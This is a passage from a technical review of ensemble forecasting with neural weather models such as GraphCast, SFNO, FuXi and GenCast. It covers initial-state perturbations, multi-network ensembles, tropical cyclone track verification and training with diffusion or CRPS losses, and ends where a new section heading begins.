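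The random fields did much better and came close to ECMWF's ensemble, but for the first five days they were no better than the single run with estimated errors. Perturbing the input therefore beat the single run only at longer lead times, when the uncertainty specific to that day's forecast starts to matter more. The ensemble also has an advantage that these scores don't measure, because each member is a complete weather map, while the statistical method treats every grid point separately.

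All three ensembles had clearly less spread than error for temperature. For the 500 hPa height, perturbing with random fields gave better calibration. The ensemble started from ECMWF's states lost spread during the first 24 hours, although ECMWF chooses its singular vectors for their fast growth. Bülte and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, since the random fields are smoother and broader than ECMWF's perturbations.

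The poor scores of forecasts started from ECMWF's initial states are weak evidence against its perturbations. ECMWF's operational analyses differ systematically from ERA5, partly because the two use different mountain heights, and the resulting forecasts had a strong cold bias from early on. Adding to ERA5 only the differences between ECMWF's perturbed states and its control analysis would have avoided most of this problem.

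### The Pakistan floods and the China heatwave

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Global Weather Forecasting Models Capture Extreme Events?*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of perturbing the input of neural networks for August 2022, when floods devastated Pakistan. They used random noise, bred vectors, and bred vectors scaled to each network's own forecast error, as in the system of Mahesh and colleagues. They ran 50-member ensembles with GraphCast, SFNO and FuXi, which switches between separately tuned sets of parameters as the lead time increases.

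Their main score measures how well the forecast probabilities separate cases with extreme rain (above the 99th percentile of daily rain) from cases without it. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for chance. The choice of perturbation seemed to matter a great deal. Five days ahead, GraphCast scored 0.42 without perturbations, 0.44 with noise, 0.49 with bred vectors and 0.62 with the error-scaled ones. Noise produced too little spread. ECMWF's ensemble scored 0.86.

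Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, extended the experiment and did not find this ranking. They added the heatwave in southern China that same month and a fourth perturbation, a smooth random pattern called Perlin noise. They also tuned the size of each perturbation separately. GraphCast scored about 0.86 for extreme rain in Pakistan one day ahead with either kind of noise or with ordinary bred vectors, and Perlin noise kept it above 0.6 until day seven. SFNO stayed below 0.44 throughout, possibly because a separate network calculates its rainfall and was trained on ERA5 instead of SFNO's own forecasts.

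The heatwave was easier to predict. GraphCast with smooth Gaussian noise scored 0.94 one day ahead, close to AIFS ENS's 0.96, and was significantly better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble up to day six. Temperature extremes cover large areas and last for days, while extreme rain depends on small-scale processes that ERA5 represents poorly.

Worldwide, the choice of perturbation explained less than 10% of the differences in CRPS and in the error of the ensemble mean. The choice of network explained nearly all the rest. For most variables, the perturbation explained 30–50% of the differences in spread one day ahead, and less at longer lead times. These percentages depend on which perturbations and networks are compared. The four perturbations had already been tuned, which removes much of the difference between them, whereas the networks included one that was very poor at rain.

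The evidence is also limited to forecasts from a single month, the same month as the four start times used for tuning. The score for extremes does not test reliability, because halving every probability would leave it unchanged. A single run can only give a probability of zero or one, so any ensemble gains something on this score from having more levels of probability. In maps of three-day rain forecasts for Pakistan, the perturbed ensembles still had slightly less spread than ECMWF's.

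Almeida and colleagues probably reached a different conclusion about random noise from Bülte and colleagues because they used larger, smoother noise. Its standard deviation was 35% of the variable's climatological standard deviation, hundreds of times larger in relative terms than that of Bülte and colleagues' noise. A network removes much of the noise that changes abruptly from one grid point to the next, but it can respond to a smooth pattern as it would to a real change in the weather.

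### Combining perturbations with separately trained networks

Mahesh and colleagues addressed the missing model error by training the same SFNO design 29 times, each time from different random starting parameters. The networks have 1.1 billion parameters each and were trained on the same ERA5 data, but they produce slightly different forecasts. Each network makes two forecasts from one bred vector, so the standard ensemble has 58 members. The perturbations are 0.35 times as large as the network's typical error at 48 hours.

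Perturbing the inputs adds spread mainly early in the forecast, and using several networks adds it mainly later. In tests with 52 start dates from 2018, an ensemble of 29 networks with unperturbed inputs had too little spread early on. An ensemble of one network with 58 inputs perturbed by bred vectors had too little after three to five days. Combining the two methods brought the spread-error ratio close to 1 at longer lead times.

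They then tested the combined system on 732 start times in 2020. It still had too little spread in the first days for every variable shown except the 500 hPa height. By CRPS, it was about 12 to 18 hours behind IFS-ENS for most variables and equal to it for the east–west wind near the ground. They scored each system against its own kind of analysis.

The design of the network also affected the spread. Mahesh and colleagues compared SFNO versions with 48 million, 218 million and 1.1 billion parameters, using lagged ensembles. The largest, which also compresses its input least, had the spread-error ratio closest to 1. They avoided training over several steps because they suspected that it increased the blur. As a result, the members lost some detail in the first 24 hours but did not become smoother after that.

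Adding networks beyond about 29 did not further increase the forecast spread at five days, so 29 are enough to sample how this design varies between training runs. They do not capture model errors that come from ERA5 or the shared design, because those errors appear in every network and add nothing to the spread.

### What thousands of members add

In a second paper, Mahesh and colleagues gave each of the 29 networks 256 perturbed inputs, for a total of 7,424 members. They ran a 15-day ensemble forecast from each day of June, July and August 2023. Each ensemble forecast took 45 minutes on 256 graphics processors. The 12 variables they saved from all the forecasts took up about two petabytes.

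The main benefit is for rare outcomes. If an outcome has probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $M$ independent members contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^M$$

An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of appearing in at least one member of a 50-member ensemble, and a 99.9% chance with 7,424 members. For temperature averaged over all land, the most extreme member of the huge ensemble was typically four standard deviations from the mean. Reaching five standard deviations would take about a million members.

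More members also make the estimated probabilities less noisy. In a ten-day forecast for Shreveport, Louisiana, 10 of 58 members predicted extreme heat, giving a probability of 17% with a 95% confidence interval of 9–28%. In the huge ensemble, 1,340 members predicted it, giving a probability of 18% with an interval of 17–19%. The 10 members in the smaller ensemble are also too few to show how severe the heat might become.

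The narrow interval covers only the error from the limited number of members. It treats all 7,424 as independent, although each network produces 256 of them. Suppose the probabilities from different networks vary by 5 percentage points because of training. The average over 29 networks is then uncertain by $5/\sqrt{29}$, or 0.9 points, which is twice the sampling error of the huge ensemble and does not shrink as each network receives more inputs.

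Ordinary scores barely changed. The CRPS improved by less than about 5% compared with the 58-member version, and by the factor $1+1/M$, a consistent ensemble would improve by only 1.7%. The error of the best member at each place fell by up to half, which may help researchers study how an extreme event developed but does not help forecasters, because they cannot tell in advance which member will be best.

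Mahesh and colleagues also counted how often the actual temperature was higher than in any member. Among cases warmer than normal, this happened with IFS-ENS 3.5% of the time, and the huge ensemble captured the vast majority of those cases. Most of these misses are expected with 50 members, because the actual temperature should exceed all of them in 1 of 51 cases overall, or about 2%, and in up to twice that share of the warm cases.

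The huge ensemble did worse than an ensemble of its size should. In another 0.32% of cases, it missed an event that IFS-ENS captured. A consistent ensemble of 7,424 members should miss only about 0.01% of all cases on the warm side, or 0.03% of the warm ones. Mahesh and colleagues suggest that a biased ensemble mean may be the cause. Adding members shows the network's forecast distribution more precisely but cannot correct it, so its most extreme probabilities need to be checked separately against past events.

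### A GraphCast ensemble with real observations

Data assimilation corrects the ensemble members with new observations every few hours, whereas a free-running forecast does not. In *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026) tested whether GraphCast could maintain a useful ensemble during data assimilation.

Their system uses an ensemble Kalman filter to update 20 members every six hours, and a separate variational analysis that uses the differences between those members to set how far each observation influences its surroundings. After each update, the system shifts the members so that their mean matches the variational analysis. The ensemble model therefore contributes only the differences between members, and any drift in its mean disappears at the next update.

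Toedtli and colleagues ran the system for a month in spring 2018 with real observations, including satellite measurements of microwave radiation. In one configuration, the physics-based model MPAS produced all the forecasts on a 120 km grid. In the other, GraphCast replaced MPAS for the 20 members, while MPAS still made the main forecast.

The two ensembles had very similar spread for all variables, except near GraphCast's upper boundary. The main six-hour forecast also had a slightly lower error with GraphCast's members, so the differences between those members were at least as useful for weighting observations. The results were worse near the boundary, probably in part because the system had to extrapolate GraphCast's output above its highest level.

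GraphCast's ensemble matched the spread of a coarse physics-based model's ensemble, but both were underdispersive, meaning their spread was too small for their forecast errors. Toedtli and colleagues attribute this to the filter, which tends to underestimate the remaining uncertainty, and to model error that neither ensemble represents.

Both ensembles also needed inflation to maintain their spread. After every update, the system averaged each member's perturbation with its perturbation from before the update, then restored 75% of the remaining loss of spread. If an update cut the spread from 1.0°C to 0.6°C, this last step alone would bring it back to 0.9°C. The forecast would then have to increase the spread by only 11% in six hours to return it to 1.0°C, while errors that double daily grow by 19% in that time. Maintaining spread under these conditions is a fairly mild test of error growth.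 But the best inflation settings were identical for the two models, so GraphCast needed no more inflation than the other model. Earlier neural systems had needed more, and some had become unstable.

### Why the spread holds up there

Repeated updating probably explains part of the difference. GraphCast's spread fell during the first two days of the experiment and then recovered. Over the eight cycles in those two days, patterns that the network damps could die out while patterns that it amplifies remained. A perturbation added to a free-running forecast has not been through such cycles, so the early loss of spread happens during the forecast itself. This may be why the spread shrank in Pangu-Weather.

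Breeding is meant to provide the same preparation. Almeida and colleagues found it no better than smooth noise, but they used only three cycles, or 18 hours. That may have been too short to show the effect of longer breeding, since GraphCast took two days to recover. Their result does show that smooth, large-scale noise persists in these networks well enough to produce spread without breeding.

Lead time is probably at least as important. Toedtli and colleagues measured the spread after six hours, and each update returned the members to states close to the observations. The single SFNO network with bred vectors fell short only after several days, when its missing model error had built up. Toedtli and colleagues did not test forecasts that long, so their results don't contradict the shortfall that Mahesh and colleagues found.

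The standard of comparison also matters. Bülte and colleagues compared the spread with the actual error, and the spread of GraphCast's ensemble doesn't match its error either. The experiments also used different networks, and no one has yet tested the same network and perturbations in both settings. A direct test would start ten-day forecasts from the GraphCast members after a month of cycling and compare their spread with that of members started from fresh noise.

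### Enlarging the perturbations

Making the perturbations larger is the right way to fix too little spread if they are smaller than the real analysis error. If the missing spread comes from the network, larger perturbations can correct the average spread while making individual forecasts worse.

The table shows how this works for the ideal network for the cold front. It gives the mean and spread in °C for two days, one with the front at the dividing line and one with the front well past it, at two typical analysis errors.

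| Analysed position | Correct forecast | Perturbations the size of the analysis error | Perturbations three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 ± 5.0 | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 13.0 ± 4.2 |
| +2 | 8.2 ± 1.5 | 8.8 ± 1.3 | 10.6 ± 3.7 |

Tripling the perturbations restores much of the missing spread on the uncertain day. On the other day, when the front has almost certainly arrived, it makes the spread more than twice the correct value and the mean 2.4°C too warm. The unperturbed network gives the correct mean on both days.

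Something similar may have happened when Almeida and colleagues tuned their noise. They chose the size that gave low CRPS, low error and a spread close to the error over five days. Two random weather maps differ by about 1.4 climatological standard deviations, so Gaussian noise of 0.35 starts a member a quarter of the way to saturation. The smallest forecast differences that Lorenz measured for 1980–81 were at a similar level, and analyses have improved greatly since then. The noise therefore probably represents model error as well as analysis error.

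Enlarging the initial perturbations can be a reasonable compromise for someone who wants a low-compute ensemble for a few days ahead and has checked it against past forecasts. But it repeats the fault of ECMWF's 2002 ensemble, which had too much spread at the start to make up for slow growth later. Using models from independent training runs adds spread during the forecast, as model error builds up. Statistical recalibration can also widen the final distribution without starting every member from a state that is unlikely given the observations.

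## Hurricane and typhoon tracks: the mean track and the unperturbed track

A hurricane or typhoon moves mainly with the winds around it, averaged through most of the lower atmosphere. These steering winds are part of highs and lows thousands of kilometres across, which neural models predict well, so a network can place a storm accurately without resolving its eye. Track forecasts are also simple to check. After each storm, agencies compile a "best track" from all the available observations, and the error is the distance in kilometres between the predicted centre and that track.

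Positions are also easier to average than weather maps. Suppose every member contains a bell-shaped low that is 40 hPa deep and has a width $w$ of 100 km, and the members' centres scatter with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 100 km in each direction. Averaging the pressure maps multiplies the depth by

$$\frac{w^2}{w^2+\sigma^2}$$

which leaves a low only 20 hPa deep, though still in the right place. Averaging the positions does not affect the depth at all.

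Training on squared error pushes a network towards the averaged map, so it can predict a good track for a storm that is far too weak. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes this combination as a persistent weakness of AI weather models. In ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, a version of AIFS trained over several forecast steps had much better tracks but far weaker storms than the IFS. A version fine-tuned without the multi-step training kept most of the improvement in tracks and predicted intensity better than the IFS beyond 36 hours.

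### The error of the mean track and the average error of the members

As with the earlier identity for squared errors, the members' average squared position error equals the squared error of the mean position plus the squared spread. Forecasters usually report average distances instead of squared ones, and by this measure too, the mean position's error is never larger than the members' average error. If one member puts the storm 100 km west of its true position and another puts it 100 km east, their average error is 100 km, but the mean position is correct. If both put it 100 km east, the mean position is also 100 km off.

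The average error of the ensemble members is a poor guide to the error of the mean track unless we also know how far apart the members are. The unperturbed control run may be more accurate than either the mean track or the average member.

### Hurricane Florence with added noise

Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, tested how noise in the initial state affects Hurricane Florence's forecast track. They started FourCastNet 2 from the ERA5 state for 13 September 2018 and ran it for 84 hours. They added independent random noise to every variable at every grid point, with a standard deviation between 2% and 50% of the variable's own. They made 30 runs at each noise level. They took the point of lowest sea-level pressure as the storm's centre and averaged its distance from the ERA5 centre over the whole forecast.

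The average track error of the runs stayed low and stable with up to 10% noise. It grew at noise levels of 20% and above, although even at 50% the storm moved in roughly the right direction. The predicted storm was too weak and faded too soon at every noise level, including zero, so the noise did not cause this.

Each track on the paper's maps is a single run, the one with the median error among the 30 at that noise level. Lizerbram and colleagues did not calculate an ensemble-mean track. When they report that slightly perturbed forecasts do as well on average as the unperturbed one, they are averaging the runs' errors.

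Suppose the unperturbed run is off by 100 km and the perturbed runs also have a root-mean-square error of 100 km. The identity then gives a mean-track error of 99.5 km if their spread is 10 km, practically the same as the unperturbed track's error, and 80 km if their spread is 60 km. The small spread is more likely, because a large one would require the noise to shift the average position towards the true one, and random noise is no more likely to shift it in that direction than in any other.

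Early in a forecast, perturbations as large as the analysis error should make a run's error noticeably larger than the control run's, by about 41% in a perfect model. Noise that leaves the track error unchanged therefore represents too little uncertainty about the track, however large the noise is at the start. Tracking a storm by its lowest-pressure grid point can also miss small effects, because the grid points are 0.25° (up to 28 km) apart and the tracked position can only jump from one to another.

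In another experiment, Lizerbram and colleagues started the network from random numbers instead of weather data. Within 84 hours it produced smooth, coherent pressure maps. This agrees with what Lehmann and colleagues found for the same type of network and suggests that FourCastNet 2 removes much of the noise. But when the added noise had a nonzero average, the forecasts became nonsensical within a few steps.

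All the Florence forecasts began at the same time, so they provide one test of one storm, however many runs they include.

### Why the mean and unperturbed tracks can agree

If errors grow linearly, the members move away from the control run in all directions and their displacements cancel in the average. If the added noise decays, the members hardly leave the control run. They also stay close to it if the model responds weakly to every change in its input, including a realistic one. In all three cases, the mean track would lie almost on top of the unperturbed track.

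| Reason for the agreement | Spread compared with the error, over many storms | Effect of a realistic error pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Linear growth | About equal, if the perturbations are the right size | Grows |
| Noise that decays | Much too small | Grows |
| Insensitive model | Much too small | Hardly grows |

Suppose a model's typical track error is 150 km after three days. With linear growth and 50 well-chosen random perturbations, the spread is also about 150 km, and the mean position is typically $150/\sqrt{50}$, or 21 km, from the control run's position. If the perturbations have decayed instead and the spread is 10 km, the two positions are about 1.4 km apart. Both distances are small on a map of the Atlantic, but only the first ensemble's spread is a useful guide to how wrong the forecast might be.

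Comparing the spread with the error requires forecasts of many storms, not just many forecasts of one. Even then, a small average spread could be due to the noise or the model. To find out which, one has to run the same model with a perturbation that resembles a real analysis error.

An insensitive network can still predict an accurate track, but perturbing its input does not show the forecaster how uncertain that track is.

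A single neural run can also be more accurate than the mean track of another system. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, compared forecasts of Cyclone Tauktae, which struck western India in May 2021. In forecasts made a week before landfall, the single AIFS track was closer to the observed track than the mean tracks of 50 IFS members and 32 GenCast members. Because the models differ, this comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. The study covered only one other cyclone, Yaas. For both storms, GenCast's members were closer together than the IFS members, but its forecasts from a week ahead suggested that neither storm would reach India.

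### Perturbations that resemble real errors

In *A fast physics-based perturbation generator of machine learning weather model*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the structure of a perturbation affects its growth in FuXi. They used errors from earlier FuXi forecasts (the differences between the forecasts and the analyses for the same time), which have realistic patterns. When these errors were about as large as a typical analysis error, they grew at a similar rate in FuXi and the IFS over 72 hours. Smaller ones grew much more slowly in FuXi. Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation hardly grew.

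To build an ensemble, Pu and colleagues collected 25 errors of 36-hour forecasts from the preceding 12 days and included each with both a plus and a minus sign. They used these to estimate how errors in different places and variables vary together, then drew 50 random perturbations with the same covariances.

In 27 forecasts of five storms from 2018, including Florence, the gap between the spread and the error of the mean track was less than 60 km with these structured perturbations, but more than 200 km with Gaussian noise. The model and the storms were the same in both cases, so FuXi's small spread with noise comes from the noise and not from a general insensitivity to perturbations. FourCastNet 2 is a different network, but decaying noise is now the most plausible explanation for its stable Florence tracks too.

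The main test covered 113 forecasts of 36 storms that made landfall between 2021 and 2023. After the first day, the FuXi ensemble's mean track had about 20% less error than the IFS ensemble's in the western North Pacific and up to 40% less in the North Atlantic. The spread was close to the error in both regions.

Pu and colleagues also report the errors of the two models' single forecasts over five days. FuXi's errors were 300 km in the western Pacific and 200 km in the Atlantic, 19% and 51% smaller than the IFS's 370 km and 410 km. FuXi therefore had a similar or larger lead before any averaging, and its better mean track may come mostly from a better model, as Pu and colleagues suggest. The comparison with the IFS does not show that the mean beat FuXi's own unperturbed track.

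The match between spread and error is also partly due to tuning. Pu and colleagues chose the 36-hour interval because it gave the lowest error of the mean track and a spread-error ratio near 1 for their sample. The resulting perturbations started with 0.8 m²/s² of wind energy, compared with 0.3 in the IFS ensemble. Over 48 hours they grew 1.3-fold, compared with 4.2-fold in the IFS, so the perturbations in the two ensembles ended up with similar energy. Large initial perturbations made up for slow growth, as in ECMWF's 2002 ensemble, and probably also explain why the FuXi ensemble scored 10–20% worse than the IFS in the first 12 hours.

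Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *A Synergistic Approach*, instead searched for the perturbations that grow most in FuXi. For a model $M$ and an analysis $x_a$, they looked for the perturbation $d$ that solves

$$\max_{\lVert d\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert M(x_a+d)-M(x_a)\rVert$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation. The solution is a conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation, or CNOP. It extends the idea of a singular vector to growth that is not linear. Each further CNOP has to be at right angles to the earlier ones. The calculation is easier for a neural network than for a physics-based model, because the software that trains the network can also work out how the forecast depends on each input. Nobody has to write a separate adjoint model.

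Li and colleagues used FuXi to run 31-member ensembles for 91 forecasts of 62 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each ensemble had a control run and 30 perturbed runs, made by adding and subtracting 15 conditional nonlinear optimal perturbations (CNOPs), which were optimised for growth over half a day. The mean track's error was up to 32% lower than the IFS ensemble's, and the improvement was statistically significant from 36 to 120 hours. At longer lead times, the spread became smaller than the error. Li and colleagues suggest that training FuXi on squared error limits how far the members separate.

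This comparison is also with the IFS rather than with FuXi's own control run. Part of the improvement came from biases in the IFS, whose storms on average moved too slowly and too far to the left of their actual paths. FuXi's storms had almost no such bias. Averaging the IFS members did not remove the biases they shared, so the comparison reflects differences between the two models more than the effect of the CNOPs.

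The starting states also gave FuXi an advantage. Pu and colleagues started it from ERA5, which is not available in time for a real forecast. Li and colleagues criticised this and started from 12-hour FuXi forecasts instead, but those forecasts had also started from ERA5.

### How far a perturbation can move a typhoon

Pu, Mu and colleagues later calculated CNOPs for growth over five days in 12 typhoons, in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026). FuXi's unperturbed forecast for Typhoon Chanthu in 2021 stayed within 100 km of the observed track throughout. Adding a CNOP about as large as a typical analysis error moved the forecast storm more than 1,400 km away by day five, towards southern China. Random noise of the same size had much less effect.

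When Pu and colleagues put the same perturbation into WRF, a physics-based regional model, the track also moved by more than 1,400 km, so the shift was not merely a quirk of the network. The perturbation weakened a trough over western China and strengthened part of the subtropical high, which kept Chanthu from turning north. FuXi can respond strongly to a realistic pattern in the large-scale winds, even though random noise barely changes its forecasts.

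The response to that pattern was far from linear. A CNOP with a quarter of the energy, and so half the amplitude, moved the track by less than 400 km, whereas linear growth would have moved it roughly 700 km. With perturbations like these, the displacements from a plus and minus pair need not cancel, so the mean track can move away from the unperturbed one. But a CNOP is a worst case, and most analysis errors of the same size would move the storm much less.

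Pangu-Weather's sensitivity also seems to depend on the situation. *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Leung, 2026) reports perturbation experiments with Typhoon Khanun of 2023, which followed an unusual zigzag path. They show that the network's track forecasts can be sensitive to the initial state under certain conditions. Leung treats this as evidence of the butterfly effect, but ordinary sensitive dependence would be enough to produce it. Large-scale winds can carry two storms that start close together in different directions even if small-scale errors don't grow rapidly in the model.

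*How Initial Perturbations Affect AI-Driven Tropical Cyclone Predictions* (Zhu and An, 2026) tests Pangu-Weather by changing the position and intensity of storms set against average seasonal conditions. Changing the central pressure by 1–3 hPa produced a meaningful spread in the north-west Pacific, but the Atlantic needed larger perturbations. Shifting the storms by 50 km produced responses in both basins that differed from what Zhu and An expected of a model. Results from one ocean may therefore not hold for the same network in another.

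### Tracks that split

Sometimes the members' tracks separate into distinct groups instead of fanning out evenly. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Solving the puzzle of tropical cyclone track bifurcation*, examined 1,179 storms in the Northern Hemisphere from 2011 to 2025 and found a strong split in 61 of them, about 5%.

The mean track is a poor guide when a storm could make landfall in either of two widely separated places. If a typhoon has a 70% chance of hitting one coast and a 30% chance of hitting another 1,000 km away, the mean position lies in the sea between them, 300 km from the likelier landfall.

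| Forecast position | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Chance of an error below 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier coast | 300 km | 548 km | 70% |
| Mean position | 420 km | 458 km | 0% |
| A random member | 420 km | 648 km | 58% |

The mean track has the lowest root-mean-square error because the mean minimizes expected squared error. But verification reports usually give the average distance between the forecast and observed positions, and by that measure a track to the more likely coast is the better forecast. The mean track doesn't show the storm reaching either coast, though an emergency manager needs to know about both.

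An ensemble can also miss the correct track entirely, while its small spread makes the wrong one look reliable, as happened with Typhoon Khanun. The storm formed on 26 July 2023, and in all ECMWF forecasts up to 29 July, every member's track headed towards China, with little spread. Tracks towards Japan first appeared on 30 July. Khanun then stalled offshore and turned sharply towards Japan. The problem in the earlier forecasts was that no member had the right track, not that averaging had combined two possible tracks.

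More members would help if the missing track is rare in the model's forecasts, since a track with a 2% chance is absent from 36% of 50-member ensembles. Pu and colleagues (2025) found that Chanthu made landfall in Japan in some members of a 2,000-member FuXi forecast, but in none of the members of the 50-member FuXi ensemble or the IFS ensemble. The extra members hardly changed the error of the mean track. But if the model's steering winds are wrong in every member, a larger ensemble may still miss the right track.

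Zou and colleagues traced the splits to what they call fate boundaries, lines in the steering flow that separate neighbouring points from which storms would head in very different directions. To find these lines, they removed the storm's own circulation from the wind field, averaged the remaining wind over the storm's depth, and released imaginary storms at many points. Their calculation includes the slow drift of a cyclone relative to the winds around it.

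For Khanun, pairs released 50 km apart on either side of such a boundary were about 1,000 km apart five days later, one in China and the other near Japan, so the distance between them doubled about every 28 hours.

Forecasters traditionally look for track splits where opposing steering winds nearly cancel. In a simplified flow with two vortices, Zou and colleagues found that one pair of tracks could start in such a region and stay together, while another could start outside it and separate. Pairs separated when their tracks started on opposite sides of a boundary whose position depends on how the winds change over the following days.

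All 61 split forecasts had a fate boundary near the storm, typically within 200 km. In ECMWF's single forecast for Khanun, the boundary and the turn towards Japan were visible on 27 July, three days before any ensemble member made the turn. This suggests that a single forecast can contain evidence of a track that its storm does not take.

Zou and colleagues chose these storms because their tracks split, so the 61 cases do not show how often a boundary would give a false alarm. They propose starting members on both sides of a boundary. This would make the ensemble less likely to miss a track, but a centre would then have to weight the members, because the share of members following each track would no longer represent that track's probability.

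Neural ensembles can also miss a track. Zou and colleagues report that WeatherNext 3, a recent Google DeepMind model, missed the track of Typhoon Khanun.

### The operational record

The most successful neural model for storm tracks so far is Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, a probabilistic model that Ferran Alet and colleagues describe in a *Nature* paper of August 2026. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, for storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day track forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, with a typical error of around 100 km. The model used a grid of about 28 km.

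Google DeepMind ran 50 ensemble members in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. In a consistent ensemble, this increase would lower the error of the mean track by only about 1%, so the extra members mainly help forecast rare tracks and sudden strengthening.

According to the National Weather Service, the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its operational forecasts in 2025, after testing them with its partners. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the centre's official results for that season.

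| Basin | Official forecasts issued | Official error at 12 hours | Official error at 120 hours | Lead times at which DeepMind's mean track was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | 240 | 37 km | 300 km | 12–72 hours, slightly |
| Eastern North Pacific | 298 | 35 km | 185 km | 48–120 hours |

The comparison with DeepMind's model leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because its forecasts were not yet available. In the eastern Pacific, the model's mean track also beat every method that combines several models when forecasting 48 to 120 hours ahead. The official forecasters had the advantage of seeing guidance from many models before deciding on a track.

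These results show that the mean track of a neural ensemble can compete with the best official forecasts, but not how much of its accuracy comes from averaging. Measuring that would require comparing the mean track with single forecasts from the same model.

Cangialosi and colleagues provide a rough comparison for physics-based forecasts. In the Atlantic in 2025, the mean track of the US global ensemble was more accurate than the track from the single US global forecast, especially at longer lead times. Over 2023–25, the difference was small. The ensemble uses a coarser grid than the single forecast, so averaging is not the only difference between them.

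Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was difficult to forecast, with weak steering winds and large differences between models. Zou and colleagues found a split in the ensemble tracks for this storm, among others. Four days before landfall, the official forecast track over western Jamaica was off by only 20 km, according to NOAA. DeepMind's model was about as accurate as the official forecast or slightly better, and much more accurate than the other individual models.

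Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's neural model AIFS, like DeepMind's model, had lower track errors than the official forecast and the IFS in a 2025 comparison across the Atlantic and Pacific. AIFS's intensity forecasts showed essentially no skill.

DeepMind's model again ranked first in preliminary figures for 2026, with a lower average track error than the official forecast and all other publicly available guidance. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) cites the figures, which come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, and cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. The centre published its verification of the 2025 season at the end of March 2026, so official figures for 2026 will probably follow in spring 2027.

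## Neural models trained to produce ensembles

WeatherNext Cyclones and other probabilistic neural models give a different forecast on every run, even from the same analysis. Training determines the spread of those forecasts, so nobody has to choose perturbations to create it. The randomness can come from noise that the network turns into a forecast, noise that it receives as an extra input, or variation in the network itself.

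### Turning noise into weather

GenCast is a diffusion model. For each training example, its developers took the real weather at the end of a 12-hour step and added random noise of a known strength. They trained the network to recover the clean state from the noisy one and the weather at the start of the step. Apart from some weighting, the loss is a squared error:

$$\lVert D(y+\sigma\varepsilon,\;\sigma,\;x)-y\rVert^2$$

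Here $x$ is the starting state, $y$ is the later weather, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, $\sigma$ is its strength and $D$ is the network's estimate. A forecast begins with pure noise. The network estimates the clean state, the noisy state moves part of the way towards that estimate, and these steps repeat with less noise until none is left.

Training with squared error still makes each estimate a conditional mean, but the mean now depends on the noisy state as well as the starting weather. Suppose the cold front leaves a city at either 8°C or 18°C with equal probability. For a noisy value $z$ with noise standard deviation $\sigma$, the best estimate is $13+5\tanh\big(5(z-13)/\sigma^2\big)$. Each step in the table moves the value toward the latest estimate, shrinking the distance between them by the same factor as the noise.

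| Noise strength | Noisy value | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 23.0°C | 13.6°C |
| 5°C | 16.0°C | 15.7°C |
| 2°C | 15.8°C | 18.0°C |

With strong noise, the estimate is close to 13°C, the value that a network trained on plain squared error would forecast. As the noise falls, the estimate moves to one of the two possible temperatures. If the noisy value had started below 13°C, it would have ended at 8°C. Over many runs, about half the members end at each temperature.

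The disadvantage of diffusion models is the amount of computation they need. *Data-driven ensemble forecasting with the AIFS* (Alexe, Lang and colleagues) describes an ECMWF diffusion model that needs 20 denoising steps for every 12 hours of forecast, or 600 for 15 days. A network that produces six hours of weather in one pass needs only 60 passes for the same period. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reports that GenCast takes eight minutes to produce one 15-day member and FourCastNet 3 takes one minute, though on different processors.

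### Rewarding differences between members

Instead of removing noise in stages, a network can learn from an ensemble score directly. During training, it makes two forecasts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, from the same analysis with different noise. The fair CRPS then compares them with the outcome $y$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}|x_1-x_2|$$

The first part pulls both forecasts towards the outcome, and the second lowers the loss when they differ. Squared error has no such second part. Suppose the outcomes are normally distributed around the network's average forecast with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the members scatter around the same average with a spread of $s$. The expected losses are

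$$\text{squared error: } \sigma^2+s^2, \qquad \text{fair CRPS: } \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}-\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Squared error is smallest when $s=0$, so training on it removes any effect of the noise. The fair CRPS is smallest when $s=\sigma$. For $\sigma=2$°C:

| Spread of the members | Average squared error of a member | Average fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 4 | 1.60°C |
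| 1°C | 5 | 1.22°C |
| 2°C | 8 | 1.13°C |
| 4°C | 20 | 1.31°C |

Each training example has only one outcome, but the network can still learn the spread because it uses the same parameters for thousands of similar situations. If the ensemble members are too close together, outcomes fall outside their range too often, and training can lower the average loss by moving the members apart.

The fair CRPS is flawed as a training loss because, if one of two members matches the outcome exactly, the score is zero however wrong the other is. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, therefore mixed 95% of the fair score with 5% of the usual one. With this "almost fair" CRPS, a second member that misses by 10°C adds a penalty of 0.125°C, enough to keep it from drifting far from the outcome. The change worsens calibration only slightly. With normally distributed errors, two members get their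 best average score with 95% of the correct spread, compared with 38% under the usual formula.

### Noise as an input

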